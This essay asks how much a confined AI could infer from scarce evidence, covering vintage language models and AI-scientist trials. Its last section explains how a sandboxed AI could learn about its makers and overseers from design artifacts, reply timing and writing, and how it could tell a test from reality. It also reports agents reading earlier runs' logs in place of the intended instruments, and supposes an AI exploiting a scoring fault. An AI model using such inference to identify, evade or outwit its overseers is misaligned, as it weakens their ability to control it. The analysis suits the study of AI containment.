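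The webcam records a red patch that keeps its shape for a fifteenth of a second. Objects that stay coherent that long exist in many imaginable worlds, including cellular automata, and the rendered apple had no chemistry. The more persuasive version of the argument reasons from the existence of the computer's makers, but it hardly depends on the frames. Even before it sees an apple, an AI that knows it is running on a computer has evidence that the world outside contains stable matter and beings capable of building computers.

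The argument also supports quantum mechanics much more than it does Einstein's theory of gravity. Stable atoms depend on quantum effects, whereas ordinary stars and planets would behave almost the same way under Newton's theory. At the surface of the Sun, the relativistic correction to gravity is about two parts in a million.

There is, however, a respectable theoretical link between a falling apple and general relativity. Physicists have found that a theory that obeys both quantum mechanics and special relativity has little freedom in how it describes gravity. As one reader pointed out, a long-range attraction that acts on everything alike has to resemble general relativity when it is weak. A reasoner that already knew quantum mechanics and special relativity could therefore get from a falling apple to Einstein's theory quite quickly. This is probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's sentence,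 but the reasoner could not infer special relativity from the frames, because the apple's shadow does not measurably lag behind the apple.

### What it means to consider a theory

Defenders can also point out that the calculation does not contradict Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that general relativity would be under consideration. One reader observed that people can weigh perhaps three or four theories at a time, while a superintelligence could actively consider far more. It could then be considering a theory to which it assigned a very small probability.

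On this reading the sentence is quite likely true, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the apple. The 585 bits support the spaceship and the constant force from the ground as much as they support Einstein's theory. The AI could single out Einstein's theory only if it found that theory simple. For anything an AI might plan to do with apples, the rule "they speed up by 7 pixels per frame, every frame" would work as well as either theory.

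### Eddington's physicist under the clouds

In *The internal constitution of the stars* (1926), Arthur Eddington imagined a physicist on a cloud-covered planet who cannot see the stars and has never heard of them. The physicist calculates what would happen inside globes of gas of increasing mass, the first of 10 grams, the second of 100 grams, and so on. In each globe, gas pressure and radiation pressure together resist compression by gravity.

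Radiation supplies 0.16 per cent of the pressure in the 32nd globe, 10.6 in the 33rd, 57 in the 34th and 85 in the 35th. It supplies almost none in smaller globes and almost all in much larger ones. The physicist would expect something interesting to happen in the narrow range between, and Eddington wrote that what happens is the stars. When the clouds part, the physicist sees a thousand million globes of gas, nearly all with masses between those of the 33rd and 35th.

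The change is sudden because of the relation behind the table. If w is the radiation's share of the pressure, M the mass of the globe and μ the average mass of a gas particle (its molecular weight), then

w / (1 − w)⁴ = k μ⁴ M²

where k is a combination of constants that physicists can measure in a laboratory. Each tenfold increase in mass multiplies the right-hand side by 100, so w goes from nearly nothing to nearly everything within a few globes.

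This is an impressive prediction from a sealed room, but the physicist already has the laws of gravity, gases and radiation, and accurate values for their constants. Measuring the strength of gravity, for example, requires an experiment like Cavendish's. He also has to guess what the globes are made of, and the guess matters because halving the molecular weight quadruples the mass at which radiation becomes important. Eddington, like most astronomers of his day, greatly underestimated how much hydrogen stars contain.

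Eddington also knew the observed masses of stars. The cloud-bound physicist can calculate the pressures, but needs a further argument to conclude that radiation limits the size of stars. In a footnote in *The internal constitution of the stars*, Eddington concedes that nobody had proved this mathematically, and that the speculation rested on agreement with the masses astronomers observed. The step from the table to real stars therefore depended on observations the cloud-bound physicist could not make.

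### Weisskopf's physicists indoors

In 1977 the physicist Victor Weisskopf used a similar thought experiment to make the opposite point. He imagined intelligent theoretical physicists who had lived in closed buildings since birth and had never seen a natural structure. He thought they would probably predict atoms, molecules, crystals and gases, but "most likely not the existence of liquids" (quoted in Evans, Frenkel and Dijkstra, 2019, *From simple liquids to colloids and soft matter*).

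These physicists already have the laws they need, since Weisskopf supposed that liquids should follow from quantum mechanics. They would miss liquids because the consequences of those laws are hard to work out. Even real physicists, who had seen liquids all their lives, had no theoretical framework for them until the 1950s, according to Evans and colleagues, and a good theory of simple liquids emerged only by the early 1970s, with help from computer simulations.

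Whether a substance can be a stable liquid also depends on how its particles attract each other. Evans and colleagues describe suspensions of particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, whose attraction experimenters can adjust. Without attraction, the particles form a fluid and a crystal but never separate into liquid and gas. If the attraction is too short-ranged, a separate liquid is still not stable.

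A superintelligence might do much better than Weisskopf's physicists, because greater computing power addresses their difficulty. But the example also shows how hard it is to infer physical laws from the existence of apples. To decide which laws allow apples, a reasoner has to derive the behaviour of living things from each candidate set of laws, and human physicists struggled to derive water from the right one. A single frame with a drop of water on the apple would spare Weisskopf's physicists decades of work, because they could look for the liquid they had failed to predict.

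### Dyson's mathematicians

The best historical support for Yudkowsky's remark about Riemann comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's lecture *Missed Opportunities* (1972). Dyson argued that mathematicians could have found special relativity decades before Einstein by taking Maxwell's equations of 1865 seriously.

The argument turns on how a description of events changes for an observer moving at speed u. In Newton's mechanics, positions and times change like this:

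x′ = x − ut, t′ = t

Maxwell's equations keep their form under a different rule:

x′ = β(x − ut), t′ = β(t − ux/c²), where β = 1/√(1 − u²/c²)

If c becomes infinite, Maxwell's rule turns into Newton's. The changes that each rule generates form a mathematical group, and the group with a finite c has the simpler structure. The mathematician Hermann Minkowski said in 1908 that a colleague might have guessed from this alone that nature uses the finite value, though he admitted that mathematicians were making this point only in hindsight.

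Dyson then argues that Minkowski's group, once extended to include shifts in space and time, is itself a limiting case of a simpler group, which describes an empty, expanding universe. He concludes that someone bold enough to follow the mathematics in 1908 would have predicted the expansion of the universe twenty years before Edwin Hubble observed it. The same mathematics would have led them to curved space-time, and so part of the way to general relativity.

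This partly supports the idea that a strong mathematician could write down relativity with little help from observation. But the mathematicians in question had Maxwell's equations, which summarised decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism. Although the equations were right, most physicists treated them as speculation for twenty years, until Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in the 1880s.

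Mathematics also does not settle which group describes nature. In 1968 Henri Bacry and Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond proved that, under reasonable conditions, exactly eight groups could describe a uniform universe. Dyson notes that only three correspond to orthodox physics, and that the other five are "just as good, mathematically speaking". Choosing one of the eight takes only three bits, but those bits have to come from observation, and a falling apple supplies some of them. One of the eight groups describes a universe, named after Lewis Carroll, in which nothing ever moves, and any two frames of the apple would rule it out. The frames cannot distinguish the three orthodox universes, which differ in whether the speed of light is finite and whether space-time is curved.

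Particle physicists today have a similar problem with a longer list. Amodei calls them "very ingenious" and blames their trouble on a lack of data. He describes biology much as titotal does, as short of clear data that isolate one effect from the "10,000 confounding things" going on around it.

Amodei also gives an example in which scientists already had the data they needed. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A more capable reasoner with the same records might have realised this much sooner, but it would still have needed a laboratory to test whether the method worked.

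## Whether AI systems have rediscovered physics from a restricted record

Dyson wondered what mathematicians could have discovered if they had taken Maxwell's equations more seriously. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a similar experiment with AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success in this "Einstein Test" as a sign of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

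The year he chose makes the test easier than it may sound. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and, in a 1907 review article, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A complete library of 1911 would contain both, along with Maxwell's equations and the measurements of Mercury's orbit. Einstein still had to learn the mathematics of curved spaces, which he did from 1912 with his friend Marcel Grossmann, and then find the right equations. A model whose library stopped in 1906 would also have to think of the link between gravity and acceleration.

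Nobody appears to have run the test as Hassabis described it. It calls for a strong reasoner that has read nothing written since 1911, but language models become strong by training on enormous amounts of text, most of it recent. Researchers have so far had to give up either the strong reasoning or the ignorance of later physics. Some train models only on old books, and these models know little of later physics but reason badly. Others take the best commercial models, which know modern physics thoroughly, and put them in invented worlds where that knowledge is wrong.

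### Models with old libraries

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla trained one, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. He prompted it with evidence from physics and checked its answers for relativity and light quanta, the packets of energy that Einstein proposed in 1905.

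Such a model's answers are hard to interpret. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models were trained on text that discusses light quanta, so their answers could have contained traces of the idea. The questions can also give away information. Einstein had to work out which results mattered, but an experimenter who picks the five relevant ones from a thousand known to physicists of the time can convey up to 43 bits by the choice alone, because there are about eight trillion ways to make it.

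Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The model has 13 billion parameters. It cannot be used for Hassabis's test because its training text extends past 1915, when Einstein completed general relativity. *Introducing talkie* suggests later targets, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

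Levine and colleagues have run a more modest test of whether vintage models can learn to program a computer from a few examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem and did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie saw a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and produced the function that shifts it back by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but it is weak evidence because the model had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character.

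Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, is the closest in date to Hassabis's proposal. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98 per cent of the text comes from one collection of books in Harvard's library. Royal Society papers make up 0.13 per cent, or 70 million tokens.

### How later facts get in

Keeping later material out of a library with a cutoff date is hard. Some documents have the wrong date in the catalogue, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the full version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations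 and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that the catalogue dated by their first volume.

They measured leakage in two ways. First they gave each model descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated the probability it assigned to the wording. On average, vintage models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs than to those of earlier events, whereas a modern model showed no such drop. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly work, but a few leaked facts would hardly change the averages.

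Then they asked the models about 1,744 of the events directly. An answer passed the strict standard if it gave the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The loose standard did not require the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff (strict / loose) | Events after the cutoff (strict / loose) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
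| Talkie | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |

The table gives the instruction-trained version of each model and, for TypewriterLM, the version that leaked more. TypewriterLM's 0.1 per cent is one event out of 1,168, and Talkie's 0.9 per cent is about nine events out of 1,025.

These low figures are only weak evidence that little leaked. Talkie scored zero by the strict standard, although its makers already knew it had picked up details of the Second World War. The models also fail to recall most of their training text. By the loose standard, TypewriterLM recalls about a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its library covers about 3 per cent of the later ones. This is a rough estimate, because the library probably covers leaked events in less detail and a model can sometimes guess correctly from the description.

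A small leak can spoil the test because the hardest part of a discovery may take very few words to state. Suppose a physicist in 1911 has a thousand equally promising approaches to gravity, one of which is the mathematics of curved spaces. A footnote saying that Einstein explained gravity by curvature would supply the ten bits needed to choose it. A hundred-token footnote is about two parts in a billion of TypewriterLM's library. The leakage test uses events from Wikipedia's timelines of each century, so a model could pass it perfectly and still have read the footnote.

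Leaks of later physics into the training data weaken a negative result less than a positive one. If a model finds general relativity, a sceptic can always suspect that it learned the theory from a leaked footnote. But a model that fails despite some leaked help has failed an easier test than its makers intended.

### Weak readers with large libraries

Failure by one of these models would still reveal little about what the evidence of 1911 contained, because the models do poorly even on science questions for schoolchildren. Luo and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions, and on the harder set GPT-1900 got 23.9 per cent right, TypewriterLM 27.9 and Talkie 35.6. Most of the questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A modern model with 4 billion parameters, fewer than TypewriterLM or Talkie, scored 51.6.

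Part of the gap comes from language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in old-fashioned prose, the scores of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM rose by about four percentage points, while a modern model's fell by twelve. Bad transcription also lowers performance. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

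The models have far more data than an AI with three frames of an apple. Each of TypewriterLM's tokens is one of 32,000 possibilities, so it can be recorded in 15 binary digits, and the whole library takes about 800 billion. Three uncompressed webcam frames take about 22 million. The library is also far more useful per digit, because it contains measurements that physicists made after isolating one effect from the others. It probably lacks most of Einstein's early papers, which he wrote in German. But a model that does little better than chance on school science would fail Hassabis's test even with the best library of 1911.

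*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests both what vintage models have absorbed and what they can do with it. It has 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers from texts of the period. Models trained only on historical text did better than commercial models when scored by the probability they gave to the genuine answers, but much worse when they had to write their own. Discovery is closer to the second task, since nobody supplies a list of theories that includes the right one.

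Vintage models will improve, but the supply of historical text limits how much. Levine and colleagues planned a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) for the summer of 2026, and estimate that enough text survives to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems in the experiments described next, which struggled with laws much simpler than Einstein's.

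### Invented worlds with instruments

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, avoided the problem of old libraries by making up new laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds that ARIA's researchers built, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules unlike anything on Earth, and the AI had three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. ARIA has kept the details private so that they don't end up in the training data of later models.

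The system, called Albert, divides the work among several copies of a language model. One makes the first observations. Then a theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a director picks one to test, and a technician carries it out. They repeat this cycle until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Models from two companies then count how many of the hidden rules the theory states correctly.

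OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the rules in the cause-and-effect world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemical ones. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some of those rules were not found by any model. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

The scoring makes the models look better than they are. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, so a model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a single run would get full marks 70 per cent of the time. It also did not penalise wrong rules, which rewards theories that list many guesses. The researchers worry that if language models help design such worlds, the rules may be ones that language models find easy to think of, in which case part of an AI's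 success would come from its prior.

Still, the models found rules that they could not have looked up, and they did it by experiment. Albert could change one thing and watch what followed, as Cavendish did with his lead balls. The trials therefore support the view of Amodei and titotal that experiments matter, but provide much less evidence about passive observation. Because the worlds were fully observable, the rules that no model found were more likely missed for lack of skill or time than for lack of evidence.

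In early runs, the agents could see the logs of previous attempts or share a working directory with them, and they sometimes tried to read the old results instead of rediscovering the rules. ARIA doesn't regard this as irrational, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent, so the researchers sandboxed each run and restricted its memory. This may be the most useful result of the trials for anyone who relies on keeping an AI ignorant, because the designers meant the agents to get their information from the instruments, and the agents also used whatever else they could reach.

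### Laws in a dozen sentences

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, removed the instruments and gave models a short written record instead. This comes closer to the falling apple, although a person has already turned the observations into words. Zhang described three worlds in 10 or 12 plain statements each, without naming any law:

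- In the first world, a push determines an object's speed, where in ours it determines the acceleration. A block is therefore at full speed as soon as someone pulls it, and stops when the pull ends.
- The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because upwards is its natural direction.
- In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity falls by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a sealed cup and the size of an orbit.

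The model first had to infer rules from the statements and write them in everyday words, without terms such as "acceleration" or "friction". Then it rewrote the rules precisely, used them to predict new cases, and reviewed its own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that received only the written results of earlier stages. Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in every world. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none in Decay World.

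These totals understate how often the models worked out the laws, because failing one stage meant failing the whole trial. In the first world, the models inferred an acceptable set of rules in 11 of 15 trials. Three of GPT-5.5's trials failed only because its rules, though correct, were repetitive or badly organised. In the other two worlds, the models passed the first stage in 10 and 7 of 15 trials. The marking was also strict about vocabulary. A model lost marks for mentioning the standard answer about a feather and an iron ball, even though it was promising not to rely on it.

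Many of the real failures came from prior knowledge of physics. In four of its five trials in the first world, Gemini inferred that a push produces acceleration, as it does on Earth, although the statements contradicted this. Its training had given it such a strong prior for ordinary physics that a dozen observations did not overturn that prior. A perfect Bayesian could also start with a strong prior, but would abandon it once the observations had ruled it out.

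The models showed the same habit in their numerical predictions for Decay World. In one statement, a spring's swing shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds. The rate of 1 per cent a second is easy to find, because multiplying 10 by 0.99 a hundred times gives 3.66. The models never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they got its size wrong in 23 of 60 numerical predictions. Usually they assumed that some hidden energy was decaying and calculated the measured quantity from that. If the spring's energy fell by 1 per cent a second, the swing would fall by only about half a per cent a second, because the energy depends on the square of the swing. The swing would still be 6 centimetres after 100 seconds.

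Most of the models also failed to detect their own errors. In each world, when a trial contained an error, the model's review reported none at least two-thirds of the time. A confined AI with this weakness might have the right law among its hypotheses but be unable to rely on it.

Zhang's tests separate ability from data better than the vintage models do. By the tests' own standards, the observations were enough to determine the rules, so the failures came from the models' reasoning. Stronger models have appeared since, and they might do better with the same dozen sentences. The successes are less surprising than they seem. A law that ties speed to force is a common beginner's mistake, and histories of science routinely cover Aristotle's physics, so the models did not have to invent either from nothing.

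### Whether scarce data can lead to new axioms

A few weeks before Hassabis described his test, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at his company, argued in *LLMs can’t jump* that current language models would fail it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general rule in many cases, deduction works out what follows from given rules, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack abduction.

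Zahavy argues that neither of the first two could have produced general relativity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass were equal to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Learning by reducing errors would therefore not have led a system to a new theory of space and time. Deduction could not help either, because it starts from axioms and cannot supply new ones. Zahavy concludes that Einstein made a jump by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof, and that a language model cannot do this because it has no experience of a physical world. He suggests giving AI systems interactive simulations in which to run such thought experiments.

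Zahavy concedes that a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. He thinks it might even avoid the mistake Einstein and Grossmann made in 1913, when they rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to correct the error. If he is right, a model with Hassabis's library of 1911 might do better than Zahavy's title implies, since Einstein had already published the thought about falling.

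The claim that data were scarce holds only for data about gravity. Einstein also had Maxwell's equations and experiments that had detected no change in the speed of light as the Earth moves. He had built special relativity on these results, and it contradicts Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice such a contradiction in the literature, so the record did contain an error signal, though not in the astronomers' tables. Yudkowsky looks at the same history and concludes the opposite, that Einstein must have had enough evidence to pick out his theory.

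Zahavy gives no experimental test of his claim that language models are structurally incapable of the jump, and one test he mentions now counts against part of it. He describes the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, as a test of abductive reasoning that leaves out physical imagination. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles. Current systems can therefore invent an explanation from a few examples, at least when the explanation is a rule about coloured squares.

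Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that language models cannot make the jump but deny that it takes bodily experience. Their example is the physicist Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges light energy only in fixed amounts proportional to the light's frequency. He did this without imagining himself in a physical situation. They say he gave up an assumption of the older theory because he could not accept its prediction that glowing bodies would radiate unlimited energy. They also describe two earlier replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman reached Einstein's equations by a mostly deductive route from special relativity and quantum theory. Farmer suggests that Einstein recognised two separately developed ideas as the same thing, and that a diagram might reveal this just as well as a feeling of falling.

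Planck's case seems to show that some new axioms need no bodily imagination, but it is a poor example of an axiom found without data. In October 1900 Planck learned of new measurements of long-wavelength radiation that did not fit the best formula of the day. He found a formula that did, and spent the next weeks looking for assumptions that would justify it. Balani and Panda themselves say that his formula fitted the observations before he explained it. So the evidence had greatly narrowed the search before he arrived at the new axiom.

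One proposal is that a system can invent a genuinely new axiom only if it incurs a physical penalty for its errors, one that grows as it keeps a false rule. A language model uses the same energy to write a true sentence as a false one of the same length. The evidence offered for the proposal includes an experiment by Gamal Eldin on models of various sizes. The largest model correctly answered every question about established results but only 17 per cent of questions that went beyond its likely training, while the average uncertainty in its choice of words hardly changed.

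This shows that a model's word-by-word uncertainty is a bad guide to whether it is right, which fits the poor self-reviews in Zhang's trials, but it does not show that models lack a physical penalty for errors. Albert compares its theories with the results of new experiments, and a wrong theory can keep it running for hours longer, so its mistakes already use extra energy even though each word takes the same amount. Balani and Panda propose two tests of their idea, both of which require building hardware that uses more energy when its predictions are wrong, and they have not yet run either.

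## What a sandbox gives away about its makers and overseers

Unlike Mercury's orbit, everything in a sandbox is arranged by people, who choose its contents, build it with the tools they have, and make mistakes. A design artifact is a feature that results from these choices, tools, or mistakes, and it is evidence about the people responsible whether or not they meant to reveal anything.

How much an AI can learn from an artifact depends partly on what it already knows. An AI that has read about people can draw conclusions from a programmer's joke about a late train, while one that knows nothing of humans can use only logic, arithmetic and whatever patterns it finds.

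### Choices, tools and mistakes

Tasks and rewards correlate with what the makers want. Suppose an AI earns a point each time it moves a simulated box onto a shelf. Without knowing anything about humans, it could infer that someone outside prefers some arrangements of boxes to others. It could not infer why, because a warehouse company, a games studio and an examiner might all use the same reward. Scores can also be evidence of how the work is judged. If the same answer earns 7 points one day and 9 the next, the most likely explanation is a judge whose opinions vary, because a fixed formula would give the same score both times.

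The numbers in a program are evidence about the hardware it runs on and how its authors count. The puzzle program that forum members decoded in 2022 started from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Computers store numbers in binary, which cannot express 1.3 or 2.1 exactly, so the file held the nearest available values. The usual 64-bit format has about 3 × 10¹⁶ values between 0.1 and 10, and only 99 of them are the nearest to a decimal with one digit after the point. An arbitrary value would almost never be one of those 99, so 1.3 and 2.1 each provide about 48 bits of evidence that the program's author counts in tens.

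An AI that knew nothing of humans could find this by arithmetic, and would learn that the machine works in base two and its makers count in base ten. It might then guess that the makers have ten of something, such as fingers, but the guess would be weak, because people with ten fingers have also counted in twenties and sixties.

A programming language is harder to interpret. Its keywords are mostly English words, which are arbitrary labels to an AI that does not know English. But general-purpose languages come with many functions that a given sandbox does not need. If they include functions for opening network connections, networks probably exist. Calendar functions reveal more. They add a day to every fourth year, except for three years in every four centuries, which makes the average year 365.2425 days long. Such an awkward rule is unlikely to have been chosen for convenience, so an AI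 could infer that the makers were tracking two natural cycles, such as a planet's spin and its orbit, and that the longer one is not a whole multiple of the shorter.

Simulated physics can reflect limits on its makers' computing power. If a program updates its world 60 times a second, a ball travelling at 30 metres per second moves half a metre at each step and can pass through a thin wall without touching it. An AI that noticed this could work out the length of the step and infer that the makers were saving computation. Ways of saving data can also reflect the makers' senses. JPEG compression usually discards more detail from colour than from brightness, because human eyes are less sensitive to fine detail in colour. An AI that had never heard of eyes could still infer that the format's designers expected viewers to notice errors in brightness more readily than errors in colour.

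Bugs reflect how the makers work. If the same mistake appears in five places, somebody probably copied the code. A bug's disappearance can reveal even more, this time about the overseers. Suppose an AI collects points for a week through a scoring fault, and then the fault vanishes. A random software update would seldom remove that fault just then, so even an AI that knows nothing about humans has good evidence that someone examined its record, understood it and acted within a week.

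The timing of replies depends partly on the overseers' bodies and routines. If replies stop for many hours at regular intervals, the AI can discover a cycle of 86,400 seconds, and after a few weeks probably another of seven days. The calendar functions use the same number of seconds for a day, which suggests that the overseers organize their days by that calendar. If long messages take longer to answer than short ones, the AI can estimate how fast its overseers read. When an overseer only approves or rejects the AI's work, the choice carries at most one bit, but the second at which it arrives in an eight-hour day could carry up to 14.8 more. Most of those extra bits would reflect ordinary interruptions, such as telephone calls and lunch.

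### What writing reveals about its author

Text written by people reveals far more than any of these artifacts to a reader able to use it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine language models to infer traits such as age, sex, income and place of residence. The highest accuracy was about 85 per cent on the first guess and about 95 per cent within three. The researchers had no confirmed facts about the users, so they counted an answer as correct if it matched what a person had concluded from the same comments, sometimes with the help of a search engine.

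In one example, a user complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to turn right from the left-hand lane. About five million of the world's eight billion people live there, so two words gave the model more than 10 bits of information about the user's home. But the inference relied mostly on a fact about Melbourne that the model had already learned. A far better reasoner that had never heard of Melbourne could not have reached the same conclusion.

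Staab and colleagues used commercial anonymisation software to remove obvious personal details from the comments, but the models could still infer many traits from regional slang and context. They also simulated a chatbot that steered conversations to draw out private information, which suggests that overseers who talk freely with an AI reveal more than a fixed set of documents would.

Identifying a person from their traits requires outside records. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents searched the web and named 226 users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find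 than people who try to stay hidden.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the web with a database of LinkedIn profiles. Their system linked 45.1 per cent of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, and 99 per cent of the matches it made were correct. Lermen and colleagues describe the work as two steps, building a profile of the author and matching it to a known person. A confined AI with a few pages of its makers' writing might be able to build the profile, but without a database or the web it would have nobody to match it to.

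### Counting the bits

Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, and a few ordinary facts can supply that much. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans. About 40,000 postcodes can supply at most 15.3 bits, some 29,000 possible birth dates at most 14.8, and sex 1. Together they can supply at most about 31 bits, more than the 28 needed to single out one American among 280 million.

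An AI that knows about the world would start with many of the 33 bits needed to identify one person among eight billion. If 10,000 people work on systems like it, knowing this narrows the field to those 10,000, which provides 19.6 bits and leaves 13.3 to find. The figure of 33 bits assumes that the reasoner has a list of candidates, or at least knows what they are like, so an AI that knows nothing about humans would have to work out what a person is before it could distinguish one from another.

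The table compares several questions about the makers. If a question's possible answers are equally likely, the number of bits is the number needed to single out one of them.

| Question | Bits needed | What an AI that knows nothing of humans could use |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone with limited computing power build this? | About 10, to go from even odds to 1,000 to 1 | Balls that pass through walls, rounding, functions the sandbox does not need |
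| Which of 100 number bases do they write in? | 6.6 | Short decimals in the code |
| How long is their day, to within 1 per cent, if it could be anything from a second to a century? | 11 | Gaps between replies, calendar functions |
| Which of 24 time zones are they in? | 4.6 | Nothing, unless it also learns when people sleep and what time it is elsewhere |
| Which of 1,000 organisations do they work for? | 10 | A copyright notice or an address |
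| Which of eight billion people wrote the code? | 33 | A signature, and some way to know whose it is |
| Will the overseer switch the AI off tonight? | 1 | A message or a schedule |

The number of bits an answer needs is a poor guide to how hard the question is. The length of the day takes more than twice as many bits as the time zone, but an ignorant AI could measure the length of the day with a clock. Fano's inequality sets a minimum on the information an answer needs, but something in the sandbox still has to supply that information, and a plan to switch the AI off may leave no trace until somebody carries it out.

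Names and institutions are arbitrary, so a confined superintelligence could not learn them unless the sandbox contains a record of them. Such records are easy to overlook. Most operating systems, for example, include a list of several hundred time zones labelled with the names of real cities.

A confined AI could infer some of its makers' intentions from its sandbox, because intentions affect what people build. A reward for moving boxes is good evidence that the makers wanted the AI to move boxes. It is much weaker evidence of what they plan to do with the AI afterwards, since they might sell it, study it or delete it.

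### Somebody made the picture

Even a sandbox with only one picture contains an artifact, because somebody chose to show that picture. One reader of titotal's essay about the apple argued that this choice is itself a lot of evidence. The reader said an AI could consider which universes produce intelligent beings who would make such a picture, and could in principle work out general relativity from a rendered apple, though they thought this unlikely.

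The argument is easier to assess in terms of probability. For any hypothesis about the world outside, the chance that the AI ends up looking at the picture is a product:

P(picture | world) = P(makers) × P(they build and confine an AI) × P(they show it this picture)

Each probability on the right is conditional on the world in question and whatever comes before it in the product. A world that contains only thin gas has no makers, so the picture rules it out. The argument works for both animations and photographs.

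The apple itself matters only to the last of these probabilities. Suppose makers whose world has apples would show the AI one with probability one in a thousand, and makers whose world has none would invent something just like it with probability one in a million. The picture would then give about 10 bits of evidence that there are apples outside. These figures are made up, and the real ratio could be much smaller, because human artists also draw many things that don't exist, such as dragons. Makers could also deliberately weaken the evidence by choosing pictures at random from a collection of invented objects.

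Another reader took the argument further, suggesting that beings who can build an AI would probably have cooperated to remake the universe to their liking unless something slowed them down, such as a limit on how fast anything can travel. The pictures do not seem to come from a world remade in this way, so perhaps there is such a limit. This is ingenious, but it relies on expectations about how civilisations develop, which an AI that has never encountered one would have little basis for. A third participant complained that people who make such arguments already know the answer and can therefore ignore most of the alternatives. This complaint applies strongly to the speed limit but much less to the conclusion that makers exist.

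### Telling a simulation from reality

Makers might also try to convince an AI that the real world is just another sandbox. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would fail, and they list some of the ways an AI might notice the difference in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book:

- **Size and detail.** Reality contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, including laws of physics and evolved primates that could have produced it. It also contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Simulated worlds such as the video game Minecraft do not.
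- **Reactions that are hard to fake.** If a superintelligence makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by people and their institutions may follow within a day. Operators could easily invent a billion foolish trades, but not the way that real human traders would respond to a superintelligent one.
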